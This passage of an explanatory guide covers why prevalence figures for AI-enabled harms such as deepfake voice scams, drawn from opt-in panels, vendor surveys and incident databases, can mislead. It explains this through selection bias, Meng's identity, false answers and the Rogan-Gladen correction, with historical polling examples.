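# Estimating how common AI-enabled harms are from opt-in and convenience samples

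## What a prevalence figure claims and where figures on AI harm come from

Prevalence is the share of a defined population that has experienced something within a stated period. Health agencies estimate it for diseases and criminologists for crimes. Governments, companies and campaigners now want the same kind of figure for AI-enabled harms, such as phone scams in a cloned voice or fabricated sexual images of a classmate. The standard method is to question a probability sample, which researchers draw at random from a list covering the population, so that everyone has a known chance of selection. Because that is slow and expensive, many published figures on AI harm come instead from convenience samples, which consist of people who were easy to reach, such as volunteers in paid online panels, callers to a helpline, a company's own customers or people who appear in news stories. These people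 may differ from everyone else on the very thing the researcher wants to measure, and statisticians call the resulting error selection bias. Statistical corrections can sometimes fix it, but a larger sample does not.

### One in four Americans

Such a figure can change between the survey and its use. On March 2, 2026, Hiya, which sells call-screening technology to mobile networks, issued a press release, *State of the Call 2026*, with the results of a survey of more than 12,000 consumers in six countries. According to the release, a quarter of Americans "say" that they got a deepfake voice call during the previous year. A deepfake is audio or video made with AI to imitate a real person.

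The word "say" matters there because respondents can report only what they believed about a call, and listeners often cannot tell a cloned voice from a real one. Hiya left the word out of its headline, writing that the calls "Hit 1 in 4 Americans". It then added the people who reported such a call to the 24% of Americans who were not sure they could tell the difference, and concluded that nearly half the population had either encountered AI voice fraud or could not distinguish it from a real call.

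Hiya did not state in the release how many of the respondents lived in the United States, how it found them, whether it weighted their answers or exactly what it asked. Fieldwork ran from December 2025 to January 2026, according to Telecompetitor's *Trust in phone calls declines as AI voice scams spread* (2026). Hiya hired the survey firm Censuswide for an earlier edition, according to GSMA's *Hiya 2023 State of the Call Report* (2023). If it did the same for the 2026 edition, the respondents were probably members of commercial online panels, but this is a guess.

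The headline of TechRadar's *Deepfake worries hit a new high* reports that Americans "say" they received a call, but a few lines later the article states as fact that one in four Americans "received" one.

The last step was automatic. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a public monitor of AI incidents. Language models sort news stories for it and write each entry's title and summary, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. The entry for the Hiya story, *AI Deepfake Voice Scams Target 1 in 4 Americans*, says the calls "have targeted one in four Americans" and lead to significant financial losses, especially among seniors. By this point, respondents' belief that they had received such calls was being reported as fact, and the survey result was being applied to Americans in general. The entry also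 links the calls to losses, which Hiya never did. Hiya's average loss of $1,298 among people aged 55 and over covers phone scams of every kind.

The OECD does not verify the articles and notes that entries do not represent its official views. Citing "the OECD" for the figure therefore means citing a language model's summary of press coverage of a vendor's press release.

Hiya's earlier surveys have reached legislators more directly. In *Prepared Testimony of Matthew F. Ferraro* (2026), Ferraro told the US Senate's Special Committee on Aging that a Hiya survey had estimated that 26% of UK residents "received" a call using a voice clone. Hiya had written, in *AI Deepfake Fraud Calls Dominate Q4 Scams, Costing Consumers Millions* (2025), that 26% of UK consumers reported encounters with such calls.

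### The parts of a prevalence claim

Every prevalence claim is a fraction:

$$\text{prevalence} = \frac{\text{members of the population who experienced the harm in the period}}{\text{all members of the population}}$$

To interpret a prevalence figure, a reader needs to know which population, harm and period it covers and what unit it counts. Changing any of these can change the figure, even when the data stay the same.

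A prevalence figure first needs to specify a population. Hiya's *AI is making voice fraud worse, both in volume and in targeting* gives "one in four" for Americans but 31% for all six surveyed countries together. A newspaper could print either figure and be faithful to the survey. "Americans" is also imprecise, because Hiya surveyed consumers, and it is unclear whether the figure should extend to children or to adults without a phone.

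Hiya and Truecaller define the harm differently. Hiya describes a deepfake call as one in which scammers clone the voice of someone the victim recognises. Truecaller's *AI Scams Are Breaking the Way America Talks* (2026) reported that 29.7% of 1,614 US adults had received a deepfake call impersonating "a family member, celebrity, or public figure". A recorded pitch that imitates a film star's voice clearly fits Truecaller's category. Whether it fits Hiya's depends on what "recognises" means and whether respondents saw that definition.

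Some prevalence figures do not specify a period. Pew Research Center's *Online Scams and Attacks in America Today* (2025) found that 73% of US adults had ever experienced some kind of online scam or attack. A share like this can hardly fall from one year to the next, because people who have had the experience continue to be counted, so a regulator can learn little from it about last year. The poll behind AP-NORC's *Fifty-eight percent of adults report receiving scam attempts daily* (2026) instead measured how often people receive scam attempts, so its 58% is not comparable with Pew's 73%.

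The unit of a prevalence figure may be a person, a household, a conversation or an event, and it is the part that writers most easily change by accident. The headline of *Deepfake phone calls*, from the British consumer organisation Which?, says that AI powers a quarter of scam calls in the UK, but the survey result in the text is that a quarter of UK *consumers* received a deepfake call in the past year. A person who gets 500 scam calls a year, one of them a deepfake, counts fully toward the share of consumers but adds almost nothing to the share of scam calls.

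Hiya also has a 25% figure that counts calls. In early 2025 it ran its own detector on 8,455 calls to its network of more than 100,000 decoy phone numbers, all with enough speech to analyse, and found AI-generated audio in a quarter of them. It then examined a subset of the calls with AI-generated audio and classed 55% of that subset as fraud, which would put AI-voiced fraud at roughly 14% of the analysed calls. A journalist could shorten either of Hiya's 25% figures to "one in four", although they have different numerators and denominators.

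A survey's prevalence figure is the number of respondents who answered yes divided by the number who answered. It equals the prevalence in the population only if the respondents resemble the population in their experience of the harm and their answers are true, or if the errors happen to cancel.

Incidence is a different measure. It is the number of new events in a period relative to exposure, the number of opportunities for the harm to occur, which may be people, uses or miles. When the exposure is people, the two measures are linked:

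$$\text{events per person} = \text{prevalence} \times \text{average events per affected person}$$

Suppose a town of 1,000 people receives 250 deepfake calls in a year. If 250 residents get one call each, prevalence is 25%. If ten residents on a list of easy targets get 25 calls each, prevalence is 1%. Incidence is 0.25 calls per person in both cases. A public warning might make sense in the first case, but in the second it might be better to visit the ten residents at home.

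An incident count is the number of events that a database or complaint system records. It has no denominator and includes only what somebody reported, so it is not a prevalence figure. It can rise because the harm grew, more people used the technology, or journalists took an interest.

Multiplying a prevalence by the population gives a number of people, which is a useful check on figures that look harmless as percentages. Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026) estimates that 15 million Americans, or about 6% of adults, fell victim to scams in 2025. In Hiya's survey, one American in 12 lost money to a phone scam over a year, which would be some 22 million adults. In Truecaller's survey, 24.8% lost money, which would be more than 65 million. Gallup's total is the smallest, even though it asked about scams through any channel. Either the surveys defined a victim differently or at least one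 of them is badly off.

### Five sources of figures

Probability surveys come closest to what the fraction requires. Pew's figure comes from its American Trends Panel and AP-NORC's from the AmeriSpeak panel at the University of Chicago, both of which recruit members at random. Because the researchers know each person's chance of selection, they can calculate how far an estimate is likely to be off by chance. Many people decline to take part, so even these surveys need adjustment. Their larger weakness for estimating AI harm is what the questions cover. Pew's 73% includes every kind of online scam, whether or not AI was involved.

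Vendors and campaigns that want an AI-specific number quickly usually turn to opt-in panels, whose members volunteered, often in return for small payments. Truecaller ran its survey with Centiment, a commercial research firm. Such a panel can deliver a thousand completed questionnaires in days, and the firm can fill quotas to get the right mix of ages and regions. But nobody knows what chance any given adult had of being in the sample, so the usual margin of error lacks a sound basis.

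Advocacy-recruited samples consist of people whom a campaign, helpline or victims' group has reached. AARP, the American organisation for older people, told the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) that its fraud helpline had received more than 100,000 calls from people who had dodged a scam, people checking whether an offer was genuine, and victims and their families (Federal Register, 2024). Almost everyone in such data has encountered the harm, since that is why they called. The calls are rich evidence of how scams work, but a percentage calculated from them would be almost useless for estimating how common scams are among older Americans in general.

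Platform-sourced data are records of a company's own users, such as chat logs, which an automated classifier usually sorts. Hiya's call reports draw on what Hiya describes as a "representative sample of calls" on its own network, which includes certain Samsung phones and people who installed its app. The sample represents that network, but the network may not represent a country. Unlike surveys, platform data don't depend on people's memory. Respondents in Hiya's 2026 survey reported an average of 7.4 unwanted calls a week, about 32 a month. On Hiya's network in late 2024, the two countries with the most spam, Brazil and Chile, averaged 28 spam calls a month, and Germany, one of the six countries in the survey, averaged three. Some of the gap may come from differing definitions, since a call can be unwanted without Hiya's system flagging it as spam.

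The fifth source is incident and complaint databases, which collect reports of events. The OECD's monitor gathers news reports, and the AI Incident Database accepts any "alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system is implicated, according to its guide, as quoted in *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026). That paper treats the totals as a reasonable lower bound for most harms, because so much goes unreported. The bound is less reliable than this suggests, because some entries are not events. For example, the OECD's monitor lists the Hiya survey and a general warning from experts that AI scams would surge, the latter under the title *AI-Driven Scams Surge with Deepfakes and Realistic Impersonations in 2026* (OECD, 2026).

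Researchers sometimes use the word "prevalence" for shares of the incidents in such a database. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) does this in its study of 1,331 incidents involving children. Its figures show the make-up of the recorded incidents, but not how many children each harm reached. The study also warns that slow harms such as dependency rarely produce an event that anyone reports.

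Databases nonetheless supply most of the evidence on harm from fake content, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by an international group of experts. The report found little systematic measurement of this harm across whole populations.

### Which decisions need a prevalence figure

Many policies need only proof that a harm occurs. Ferraro's testimony describes how an employee of a British engineering firm sent criminals $25.6 million after a video call with deepfakes of the company's finance chief and others. That one case is enough to justify a warning to finance departments, or a law making the conduct a crime. When Senator Maggie Hassan wrote to voice-cloning companies, she cited how little audio the tools need, how poorly people detect clones, and cases of fraud, according to Biometric Update's *AI voice fraud draws new congressional scrutiny*. Her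 argument holds whether 25% or 0.25% of Americans are affected.

Under *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* of the U.S. Code, the FTC may propose a rule against an unfair or deceptive practice only if it has reason to believe the practice is "prevalent". It can make that finding only if it has already issued orders against the practice or if other information indicates a "widespread pattern", and neither route requires a percentage. When the FTC proposed in 2024 to ban the impersonation of individuals, it relied on public comments, its enforcement history and the thousands to tens of thousands of complaints it was receiving each quarter about romance scams and people posing as relatives. Complaint counts can meet the legal test, but they don't yield a prevalence in the statistical sense, so a federal notice that calls a practice "prevalent" may not rest on any estimate of how common it is.

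The same agency must also weigh a proposed rule's benefits against its costs, and there the size of the problem enters directly. In simplified form:

$$\text{annual benefit} = \text{population} \times \text{prevalence} \times \text{average loss per victim} \times \text{share of harm prevented}$$

If the true prevalence is a tenth of the survey figure, the benefit is also a tenth of its estimate, and a rule that looked worthwhile may not be. Complaint data do not solve this problem. Americans reported losing $21 billion to online scams in 2025, and the Consumer Federation of America, in *Senate Committee on Aging Hearing* (2026), put the true cost at 7 to 25 times that, or about $150 billion to $525 billion.

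Setting priorities requires figures that are comparable between harms. Another figure in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* comes from a survey of over 16,000 people in ten countries, in which 2.2% said that someone had generated intimate images of them without consent. Hiya's 25% for voice scams is about eleven times as high, but the true ratio could be far from eleven because the two surveys asked different people, in different countries, about harms that victims notice in very different ways. Officials also have to weigh severity, which prevalence figures don't measure.

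To judge whether a law worked, an evaluator needs to know how much a harm's prevalence changed. A survey that overstates the harm by the same number of percentage points every year still measures that change correctly, but the evaluator has to know that the bias stayed constant. In Hiya's survey of January 2025, 31% of US consumers reported deepfake fraud calls. A year later, Hiya put the figure at one in four in a press release, while describing a surge and calling the threat "no longer niche". A legislator whose anti-scam law took effect in between could claim a drop of about six points. Without the question wording and recruitment method for both years, nobody could tell whether fewer Americans were getting the calls or whether Hiya had changed its question or the mix of people it surveyed.

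## How self-selection distorts an estimate

The amount by which the mix of people in a sample distorts a prevalence estimate depends on the participation ratio, which is how many times as likely an affected person is to be in the sample as an unaffected person. If the ratio is 1, the estimate is right on average, provided people answer truthfully. If people who have had a cloned-voice call are more eager to answer questions about phone scams, or spend more time on the websites where panels recruit, the ratio is above 1 and the survey overestimates how common the calls are.

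### From the participation ratio to a wrong percentage

Take a population of $N$ adults, of whom a share $p$ have experienced the harm. Suppose each unaffected person joins the sample with probability $q$ and each affected person with probability $kq$, where $k$ is the participation ratio. The sample will contain about $Npkq$ affected people and $N(1-p)q$ unaffected people. To get the share of affected people, divide the first number by the sum of the two. $N$ and $q$ cancel:

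$$\text{share in sample} = \frac{kp}{kp + 1 - p}$$

If 2% of adults are affected by a harm and they are five times as likely to join the sample as other adults, then 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.98), or 9.3%, of the sample will be affected. This assumes that everyone answers honestly and remembers correctly. Insincere answers would add a separate error.

Suppose victims of a harm are $k$ times as likely as others to take part in a survey. If the harm is rare, the sample shows roughly $k$ times the true prevalence, because the difference in participation barely changes the size of the sample. The relative error is smaller for common experiences. With $k = 5$, a true prevalence of 50% shows up as 83%. Victims can also be less likely than others to take part. Someone whose classmates passed around a fabricated nude image may well close a questionnaire on that subject, and if victims are half as likely to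 respond, a true 2% becomes about 1%.

An analyst can't calculate $k$ from the survey alone, because the firm knows who joined but not how many affected people stayed away. Hiya's finding that 25% of Americans reported a deepfake call could result from a true share of 25% with a $k$ of 1, or from a true share of 10% with a $k$ of 3. With the formula alone, an analyst can at most try several plausible values of $k$ and report the resulting range.

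### Meng's identity

The same problem has a more general form, which the statistician Xiao-Li Meng set out and which many later studies use. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives every member of the population two numbers. One, $R$, is 1 if the person is in the sample and 0 if not. The other, $Y$, is the person's answer, here 1 for affected and 0 for unaffected. The sample's average answer equals the population average of $R \times Y$ divided by the population average of $R$, which is the sampled share $f$. Subtract the true average of $Y$, and what remains is the covariance of $R$ and $Y$ divided by $f$. A covariance is a correlation times two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of $R$ is $\sqrt{f(1-f)}$. So:

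$$\text{error} = \rho \times \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}} \times \sigma$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between joining and the answer, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the answer in the population. The identity is algebraic, so it holds exactly for any sample, random or not, as long as the recorded answers are true.

Suppose 2% of a population of 260 million adults are affected, and 10,000 adults from that population take a survey. Then $f$ is about 0.000038, the middle term is about 161, and $\sigma$ is $\sqrt{0.02 \times 0.98}$, or 0.14. With a correlation of 0.0005, the error is 0.0005 × 161 × 0.14, or about 1.1 percentage points, so the survey estimate is 3.1% instead of 2%.

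A correlation of 0.0005 would be negligible in most research, but it matters here because the sample is such a tiny part of the population that the middle term is huge. This correlation means that about 6.0 in every 100,000 affected people join, compared with 3.8 in every 100,000 unaffected people, a participation ratio of about 1.6.

Meng also translates the error into an effective sample size, the size of a simple random sample that would be wrong by as much on average:

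$$n_{\text{eff}} \approx \frac{f}{1-f} \times \frac{1}{\rho^2}$$

The survey above has an effective sample size of about 154, so the firm paid for 10,000 interviews and got an estimate only about as precise as 154 random interviews would have given. With a participation ratio of 5, the correlation is about 0.0032 and the effective sample size is about 4.

The "effective sample size" that pollsters publish is often Leslie Kish's older measure, which accounts for the precision lost when some respondents count more than others. As *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) points out, that measure does not include any remaining selection bias, so an opt-in survey can have a large effective sample size by Kish's measure and a tiny one by Meng's.

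Random selection works by keeping $\rho$ extremely small. For a simple random sample, $\rho$ is typically around $1/\sqrt{N}$, which is 0.00006 for 260 million adults, and it shrinks as the population grows. That is why a random sample of 1,000 works about as well for the United States as for Belgium. When people select themselves, $\rho$ need not shrink as the population grows.

### Why more respondents do not help

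The usual margin of error measures how much an estimate would vary between random samples of the same size, but it doesn't account for bias. In the example with a true prevalence of 2% and a participation ratio of 1.6, estimates centre on 3.1% whatever the sample size. With 500 respondents, the 95% interval runs from about 1.6% to 4.7%, which is wide enough to include the true value. With 10,000 it runs from 2.8% to 3.5%, and with 100,000 from 3.0% to 3.2%. The largest survey would look the most authoritative, but its interval would almost certainly miss the true value, a problem Meng calls the Big Data Paradox.

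Recruiting more people by the same methods does not reduce the error. If a firm recruits ten times as many people, the factor $\sqrt{(1-f)/f}$ in the identity shrinks, but the gap between the two joining rates becomes ten times as wide. The correlation then rises by a factor of about $\sqrt{10}$, which offsets the decrease. The effective sample size is 154 at both 10,000 and 100,000 respondents.

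Size starts to help once a dataset covers much of the population, but only slowly. Meng calculates that with a correlation of 0.05, data on half of all eligible US voters, about 115 million people, would give an estimate no more accurate than a random sample of 400.

Researchers can measure this correlation in election surveys, because the vote count later shows the true level of support. In the 2016 US election, Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between supporting Donald Trump and saying so in a large online survey. If the same correlation held across all of that campaign's polls, which together may have reached 2.3 million people, their combined effective sample size was about 400. Chooi (2026), in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, repeated the analysis on the 2024 edition of the same survey, whose 60,000 respondents came from the polling firm YouGov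 and resembled US adults in characteristics such as gender and race. Before weighting, the 4,222 respondents in Texas estimated Trump's vote about as accurately as 19 random respondents would have, and the 88 in Wyoming about as accurately as 17.

Chooi also partly corrected the bias by plugging the 2016 correlation into the identity for 2024, which cut the typical error in a state's Trump share from 13 points to 5. This worked because the bias was similar in both years and the 2016 result was known. The same correction isn't possible for cloned-voice calls because there is no official count to calibrate against.

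### The Literary Digest poll of 1936

Before the 1936 US presidential election, the magazine *Literary Digest* mailed about 10 million postcard ballots, mostly to names from telephone directories and car registration lists. Nearly 2.4 million people returned them. The magazine forecast 54% for the Republican, Alf Landon, and 41% for President Franklin Roosevelt, who won 61%. Counting only votes for the two main parties, Roosevelt's forecast share was 42.9% and his actual share was 62.5%, an error of 19.6 points. The conventional margin of error for a sample that size is below a tenth of a point, and an error as large as the magazine's would be typical of a random sample of about six voters.

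Lusinchi (2012), in *“President” Landon and the 1936 Literary Digest Poll*, attributes 13.7 points of the poll's error to who replied and 5.9 points to the mailing list. The textbook explanation is that the list was drawn from telephone and car owners, who were rich and voted Republican. Lusinchi tested this with a Gallup poll from May 1937 that had asked people whether they received a *Digest* ballot, whether they returned it and how they voted. After weighting, 53.9% of people who owned a car or a telephone had backed Roosevelt. If everyone on the mailing list had replied, the magazine would have predicted the right winner.

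About 31% of Landon's supporters on the list returned the ballot, against 18% of Roosevelt's, a participation ratio of 1.74, which is not extreme. With this ratio, the formula turns Landon's 43.4% support on the list into 57.1%, his two-party share of the returned ballots. Landon's supporters were angry about the New Deal, and the postcard gave them a chance to show it. Someone who has just lost money to a scam has a similar motive to answer a survey about scams.

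How much of the error came from the list and how much from non-response is less certain than the overall error. Gallup's sample was not random, and 64% of those who remembered receiving a ballot claimed to have returned it, when the true rate was 24%. Lusinchi had to correct for this and assume that the same correction applied to people who hadn't replied. An earlier estimate by the political scientist Peverill Squire, which Lusinchi cites, attributed 11 points to the list and 7 to non-response.

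The *Literary Digest*'s editors trusted their record of calling every winner since 1916. *Taking the Next Step in Exploring the Literary Digest 1936 Poll*, by Chance, Kerr and Palmer, shows that this record was weak evidence of the poll's accuracy. The poll overstated the Republican share by an average of 4.9 points per state in 1924 and 7.3 points in 1928, but few people cared because Republicans won both elections easily. The average error was only 0.3 points in 1932, then 17.4 points in 1936. Subtracting the 1932 error from the 1936 forecast would have barely changed it.

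### Vaccine uptake in 2021

In early 2021, three US surveys asked adults whether they had received a COVID-19 vaccine, while the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was counting the doses. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, compared the surveys with that count. All three started from some form of random selection.

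| Survey | How it found people | Responses | Invitees who took part | Error by mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | Random draw from active Facebook users | 250,000 a week | 1% | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | Random draw from households with a known phone number or email address | 75,000 a wave | 6–8% | 14 points |
| Axios–Ipsos | Members of a panel that Ipsos recruited by post from random addresses | 1,000 a wave | 50% | 4.2 points |

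The smallest survey was the most accurate, and its 95% intervals contained the CDC figure in 10 of 11 waves. The Facebook survey's intervals were too narrow to see on a chart and had essentially no chance of containing the CDC figure. That survey's effective sample size was below 10 in April. Bradley and colleagues allowed for errors of up to 10% in the CDC's count, but errors of that size are too small to explain gaps of 14 and 17 points.

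The differences in behaviour behind these errors need not have been large. In one week of March, the Facebook survey put uptake at 46% when the official figure was 35.2%. A participation ratio of about 1.6 remaining after weighting is enough to produce that gap.

Education was part of the cause. People with no more than a high-school education were 39% of adults but 21% of the weighted Facebook sample, and they were less likely to be vaccinated. Education cannot be the only cause, because the Household Pulse weighted by education and race and was still more than ten points too high in late May. When Bradley and colleagues reweighted one Axios–Ipsos wave using only the age and gender variables that the Facebook survey used, its error grew by just one point. Recruitment therefore seems to have mattered more than the choice of weights. However, the Axios–Ipsos question was also worded differently,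 which may explain some of its greater accuracy.

Small surveys can also be inaccurate. Two of the three other small or medium-sized online polls that Bradley and colleagues checked missed the benchmark. Surveys outside the United States had similar problems. In India, the same Facebook programme overstated first-dose uptake by 37 points on average, and a designed survey about a tenth of its size overstated it by 14, according to *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data*. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compared 34 German surveys with vaccination records for people aged 18 to 59 and found a median error of 9.8 points.

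The Facebook survey's designers accepted that it overestimated vaccine uptake but disputed the conclusions drawn from this. In *Big data, big problems*, Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021) argue that they built the survey to detect local rises in symptoms quickly, which it can do despite a bias if the bias changes slowly. They also checked how well it ranked the states by vaccination rate. In late March, when the ranking was poor, a random sample would still have needed nearly 4,000 people to match it. By early May, the survey's rank correlation with the CDC's figures had reached 0.8. An effective sample size of 10 or 20 is therefore the wrong measure for someone who wants to know which states are behind.

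They are right about that, and Bradley and colleagues found a similar improvement in the rankings by May. But the national bias grew from a few points in January to 17 in May, so the survey also exaggerated how fast uptake was rising. The bias can grow even if each person's willingness to answer surveys stays the same. Vaccination depended mostly on eligibility at first and later on personal choice, which may be more closely related to the habit of answering surveys. The bias in estimates of AI harms could grow in the same way if a scam that first hits people at random later concentrates on people who are constantly online.

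### When few people answer a random survey

Random selection does not guarantee a representative sample. For the Household Pulse, the Census Bureau started with about 144 million households, could reach 116 million of them by phone or email, invited about a million adults at random and heard back from 75,000. The available contact details limited who could be invited, and the invited people decided for themselves whether to reply.

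Defenders of opt-in panels reasonably conclude from this that modern probability surveys also depend on a model of who answers. Suppose 7% of invitees respond and a quarter of them report a harm. With no assumptions about the other 93%, the share among everyone invited could be anything from about 2% to 95%. Chooi cites a similar calculation by the economists Jeff Dominitz and Charles Manski, in which a poll with a reported error of about 3% had an error of about 49% once they allowed for the unknown views of non-respondents. To get a useful figure, an analyst has to assume that respondents resemble non-respondents of the same age, education and so on. Users of opt-in panels make the same assumption about people who never joined.

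The two kinds of survey still differ, because a known response rate limits how large the bias can be. Suppose 2% of invitees are affected, and they are as likely to respond as the response rate allows. Affected people can then make up at most 4% of respondents if half of all invitees respond, 29% if 7% respond, and the entire sample if 1% respond. An opt-in panel has no such limit, because nobody knows how many people saw the advertisement and ignored it. The limit for Axios–Ipsos is looser than its 50% response rate suggests, because that rate covers only people who had already agreed to join the panel.

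Direct comparisons also favour random recruitment. Pew ran the same questionnaire on three opt-in panels and three panels recruited from random addresses, with about 5,000 people in each, and weighted all six the same way. Kennedy reported in *Exploring the Assumption That Online Opt-in Respondents Are Answering in Good Faith* that the opt-in panels had larger errors on average across 27 benchmarks. Some of that gap comes from insincere answers rather than from who joined, so a better model of who joins would not remove that part.

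## Why false answers inflate estimates of rare harms

The participation ratio and Meng's identity both assume that people answer truthfully. When a harm is rare, even a small share of untruthful respondents can produce more false yes answers than there are true ones. Take a sample that matches the population perfectly, with 2% of its members affected. Suppose 92% of respondents answer truthfully and 8% tick boxes at random, with half of the random group saying yes. Truthful respondents who say yes make up 0.92 × 2%, or 1.84%, of the sample, and random respondents who say yes make up 4%. The survey estimate is therefore 5.8%, nearly three times the true figure, and two-thirds of the apparent victims never experienced the harm. Interviewing more people would not change this, because the share who answer at random stays the same.

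### Why the errors do not cancel

Random errors cancel out only when similar numbers of people can err in each direction. Of the 1,000 respondents in the example, 20 were affected and 980 were not. Each has a 4% chance of giving a wrong answer, so the survey misses about one real case and gains about 39 false ones.

False answers distort estimates of common experiences much less. With the same 8% answering at random, a true prevalence of 25% would be estimated at 27%, and a true 50% at 50%. An opt-in panel can therefore come close to the result of a two-party election and still be useless for measuring a harm that affects one person in a hundred. In Pew Research Center's *Q&A* on polling and AI, Courtney Kennedy says that opt-in polls may match random-sample polls on presidential approval, but have produced wrong figures for rare behaviours and for young adults.

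False answers also make rare harms look almost equally common. In the example, a harm that affects 1% of people would appear at 4.9%, and one that affects 0.1% would appear at 4.1%. An official using the survey to set priorities would see little difference between them, though the first is ten times as common.

In 1997, David Hemenway, a public-health researcher at Harvard, argued that false answers could explain most of an estimate of how often Americans use guns in self-defence. The criminologists Gary Kleck and Marc Gertz had estimated from a telephone survey that this happened about 2.5 million times a year. Only slightly more than 1% of their respondents had reported such a use, which meant that many more people could falsely claim one than could falsely deny one. A false-yes rate of 1% would therefore be enough to produce most of the estimate.

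Kleck and Gertz objected that many people who had used a gun in self-defense would hide it, since having the gun might have been illegal. Concealment can matter, but it can't lower an estimate by more than the event's true rate, which is small for a rare event. If 1% of people have used a gun in self-defense and half of them deny it, the estimate falls by half a percentage point, while a false-yes rate of 1% raises it by about one. Similarly, victims of sexual deepfakes may be ashamed to report them, but their silence can't offset the false answers unless those are very few.

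### The Rogan–Gladen correction

An analyst who knows how often a question produces wrong answers can remove their effect. The method needs two numbers. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the question catches, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it correctly leaves out. If $p$ is the true prevalence, the share of people who say yes is:

$$\text{observed} = p \times \text{sensitivity} + (1-p) \times (1 - \text{specificity})$$

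The first term counts affected people who say yes, and the second counts unaffected people who say yes. Solving for $p$ gives the correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

$$p = \frac{\text{observed} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

In the example with 8% random answers, sensitivity and specificity are both 96%. Applying the formula to the observed 5.84% gives 0.0184 / 0.92 = 2%, the true rate.

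The corrected prevalence depends heavily on the question's specificity. Suppose 6% of respondents report a harm and the question has a sensitivity of 90%. The corrected prevalence is 3.4% if specificity is 97%, 1.2% if it is 95%, and zero if it is 94%, because false answers alone would then account for every yes. Sensitivity matters far less. At a specificity of 95%, lowering sensitivity from 90% to 60% only raises the corrected figure from 1.2% to 1.8%. Sampling error adds more uncertainty. If 1,000 people took the survey, the 95% interval around the observed 6% runs from about 4.5% to 7.5%. With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, the corrected interval runs from below zero to 2.9%.

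A laboratory can measure a medical test's specificity by trying it on people known to be healthy. A survey firm can't do the same for a question about deepfake calls, because it has no group of people known not to have received such a call. It can instead ask about something that has happened to nobody, so that every yes is false. This shows how many respondents answer carelessly or dishonestly, but it misses honest mistakes, such as taking a bad phone line for a cloned voice. The real specificity of a question about deepfakes is therefore probably lower than this check suggests. The formula also applies to automated classifiers that sort chat logs, which produce both false positives and false negatives.

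### Bleach in 2020

In spring 2020, CDC researchers surveyed Americans online about how they were protecting themselves from COVID-19. Of those who answered, 4% said they had drunk or gargled diluted bleach, 4% soapy water and 4% household disinfectant. Four percent of American adults is about ten million people. But the survey result would also be 4% if nobody had done this and 8% of respondents chose yes or no at random.

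Litman, Rosen and colleagues (2020), in *Did people really drink bleach to prevent COVID-19?*, put similar questions to almost 1,400 people and added some that no one could truthfully answer yes to. Respondents claimed to have recently had a fatal heart attack, or to eat concrete for its iron content, about as often as they claimed to have swallowed cleaning products. Between 80% and 90% of the reports of swallowing cleaners came from such problematic respondents, and the rest came from people who had misread or misunderstood the question. Removing both groups left no evidence that anyone had drunk cleaners.

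The study can't show that nobody drank bleach. Even if none of 1,400 people had, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.2%, or half a million adults. Four of the six authors also worked for Prime Research Solutions, the company behind the survey platform CloudResearch, which sells tools for screening out bad respondents. But the study's design is easy to check, and false answers are a much more likely explanation than ten million people drinking bleach.

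False answers also create false correlations. In the CDC survey, people who reported dangerous cleaning practices also tended to report worse health. That relationship was no longer statistically significant in Litman and colleagues' data once they removed the problematic respondents. Someone who answers yes to everything will report both dangerous cleaning practices and illness. Similarly, a survey could find that deepfake victims suffer more anxiety or lose more money simply because the same careless respondents reported all of these.

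This also happens outside paid panels. Litman and colleagues describe Add Health, a large study of American adolescents that followed up its questionnaires with in-person interviews. On the questionnaire, 253 adolescents said they had used an artificial limb for more than a year, but only two of them confirmed it to an interviewer. Other researchers asked about drugs that do not exist, and in 1973 one group found that 4% of respondents claimed to have used one.

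### Young Americans and the Holocaust

In a December 2023 YouGov poll of Americans for *The Economist*, 20% of respondents aged 18 to 29 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew Research Center put the same statement to its randomly recruited American Trends Panel, 3% of that age group agreed (*Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results*, 2024).

Other impossible or nearly impossible claims show the same age pattern. Pew Research Center's *Has there been a Christian revival among young adults in the U.K.?* reports that 12% of young adults in an opt-in sample said they were licensed to pilot a nuclear submarine, compared with 1% of people aged 65 and over. Bogus respondents, who answer without regard to the truth, usually for the reward, often claim to be young because researchers are short of young respondents and pay for them, so the pattern does not necessarily mean that young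 people are worse at taking surveys.

Bogus respondents inflate estimates most in the subgroups they falsely claim to belong to. Suppose 8% of a sample is bogus and all of these respondents claim to be under 30, an age group that makes up a fifth of the sample. Then 40% of the respondents recorded as under 30 are bogus. If half of them say yes to a question at random, the survey will report a rate of 20% for the young even if no genuine young respondent says yes. This is an extreme case, because not all bogus respondents pick the same age group. But claims that an AI harm falls mostly on the young often make headlines, and they need more checking than claims about all adults.

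### How well screening works

The best recent test of screening methods comes from Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, a report for Pew. It used an opt-in survey of 11,114 US adults from November 2024, with respondents from a commercial marketplace for survey-takers. Four of the questions described things that almost certainly applied to nobody:

- 6% of respondents said they used Fizzypress, a social media platform that does not exist.
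- 9% said they had received payments in 2023 from the United States Railroad Administration, an agency that closed in 1920.
- 10% said they had visited the International Space Station.
- 8% said they had served on a Polar-class icebreaker, of which the United States built only two.

In total, 18% failed at least one question. If the failures had been unrelated, about 29% would have failed at least one, so many of the false answers must have come from the same people. One reason to say yes falsely is money, because many surveys begin by asking whether the respondent uses a product or receives a benefit, and they may end early for people who say no.

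Mercer compared three ways of removing bogus respondents. The first excluded everyone who had said yes to any of the four trap questions. The second used Sentry, CloudResearch's automated screening system, which asks a few questions before the survey begins and checks the respondent's device, location and browser. The third, voter-file matching, asks for a name and address and keeps only people who appear in a national database of registered voters.

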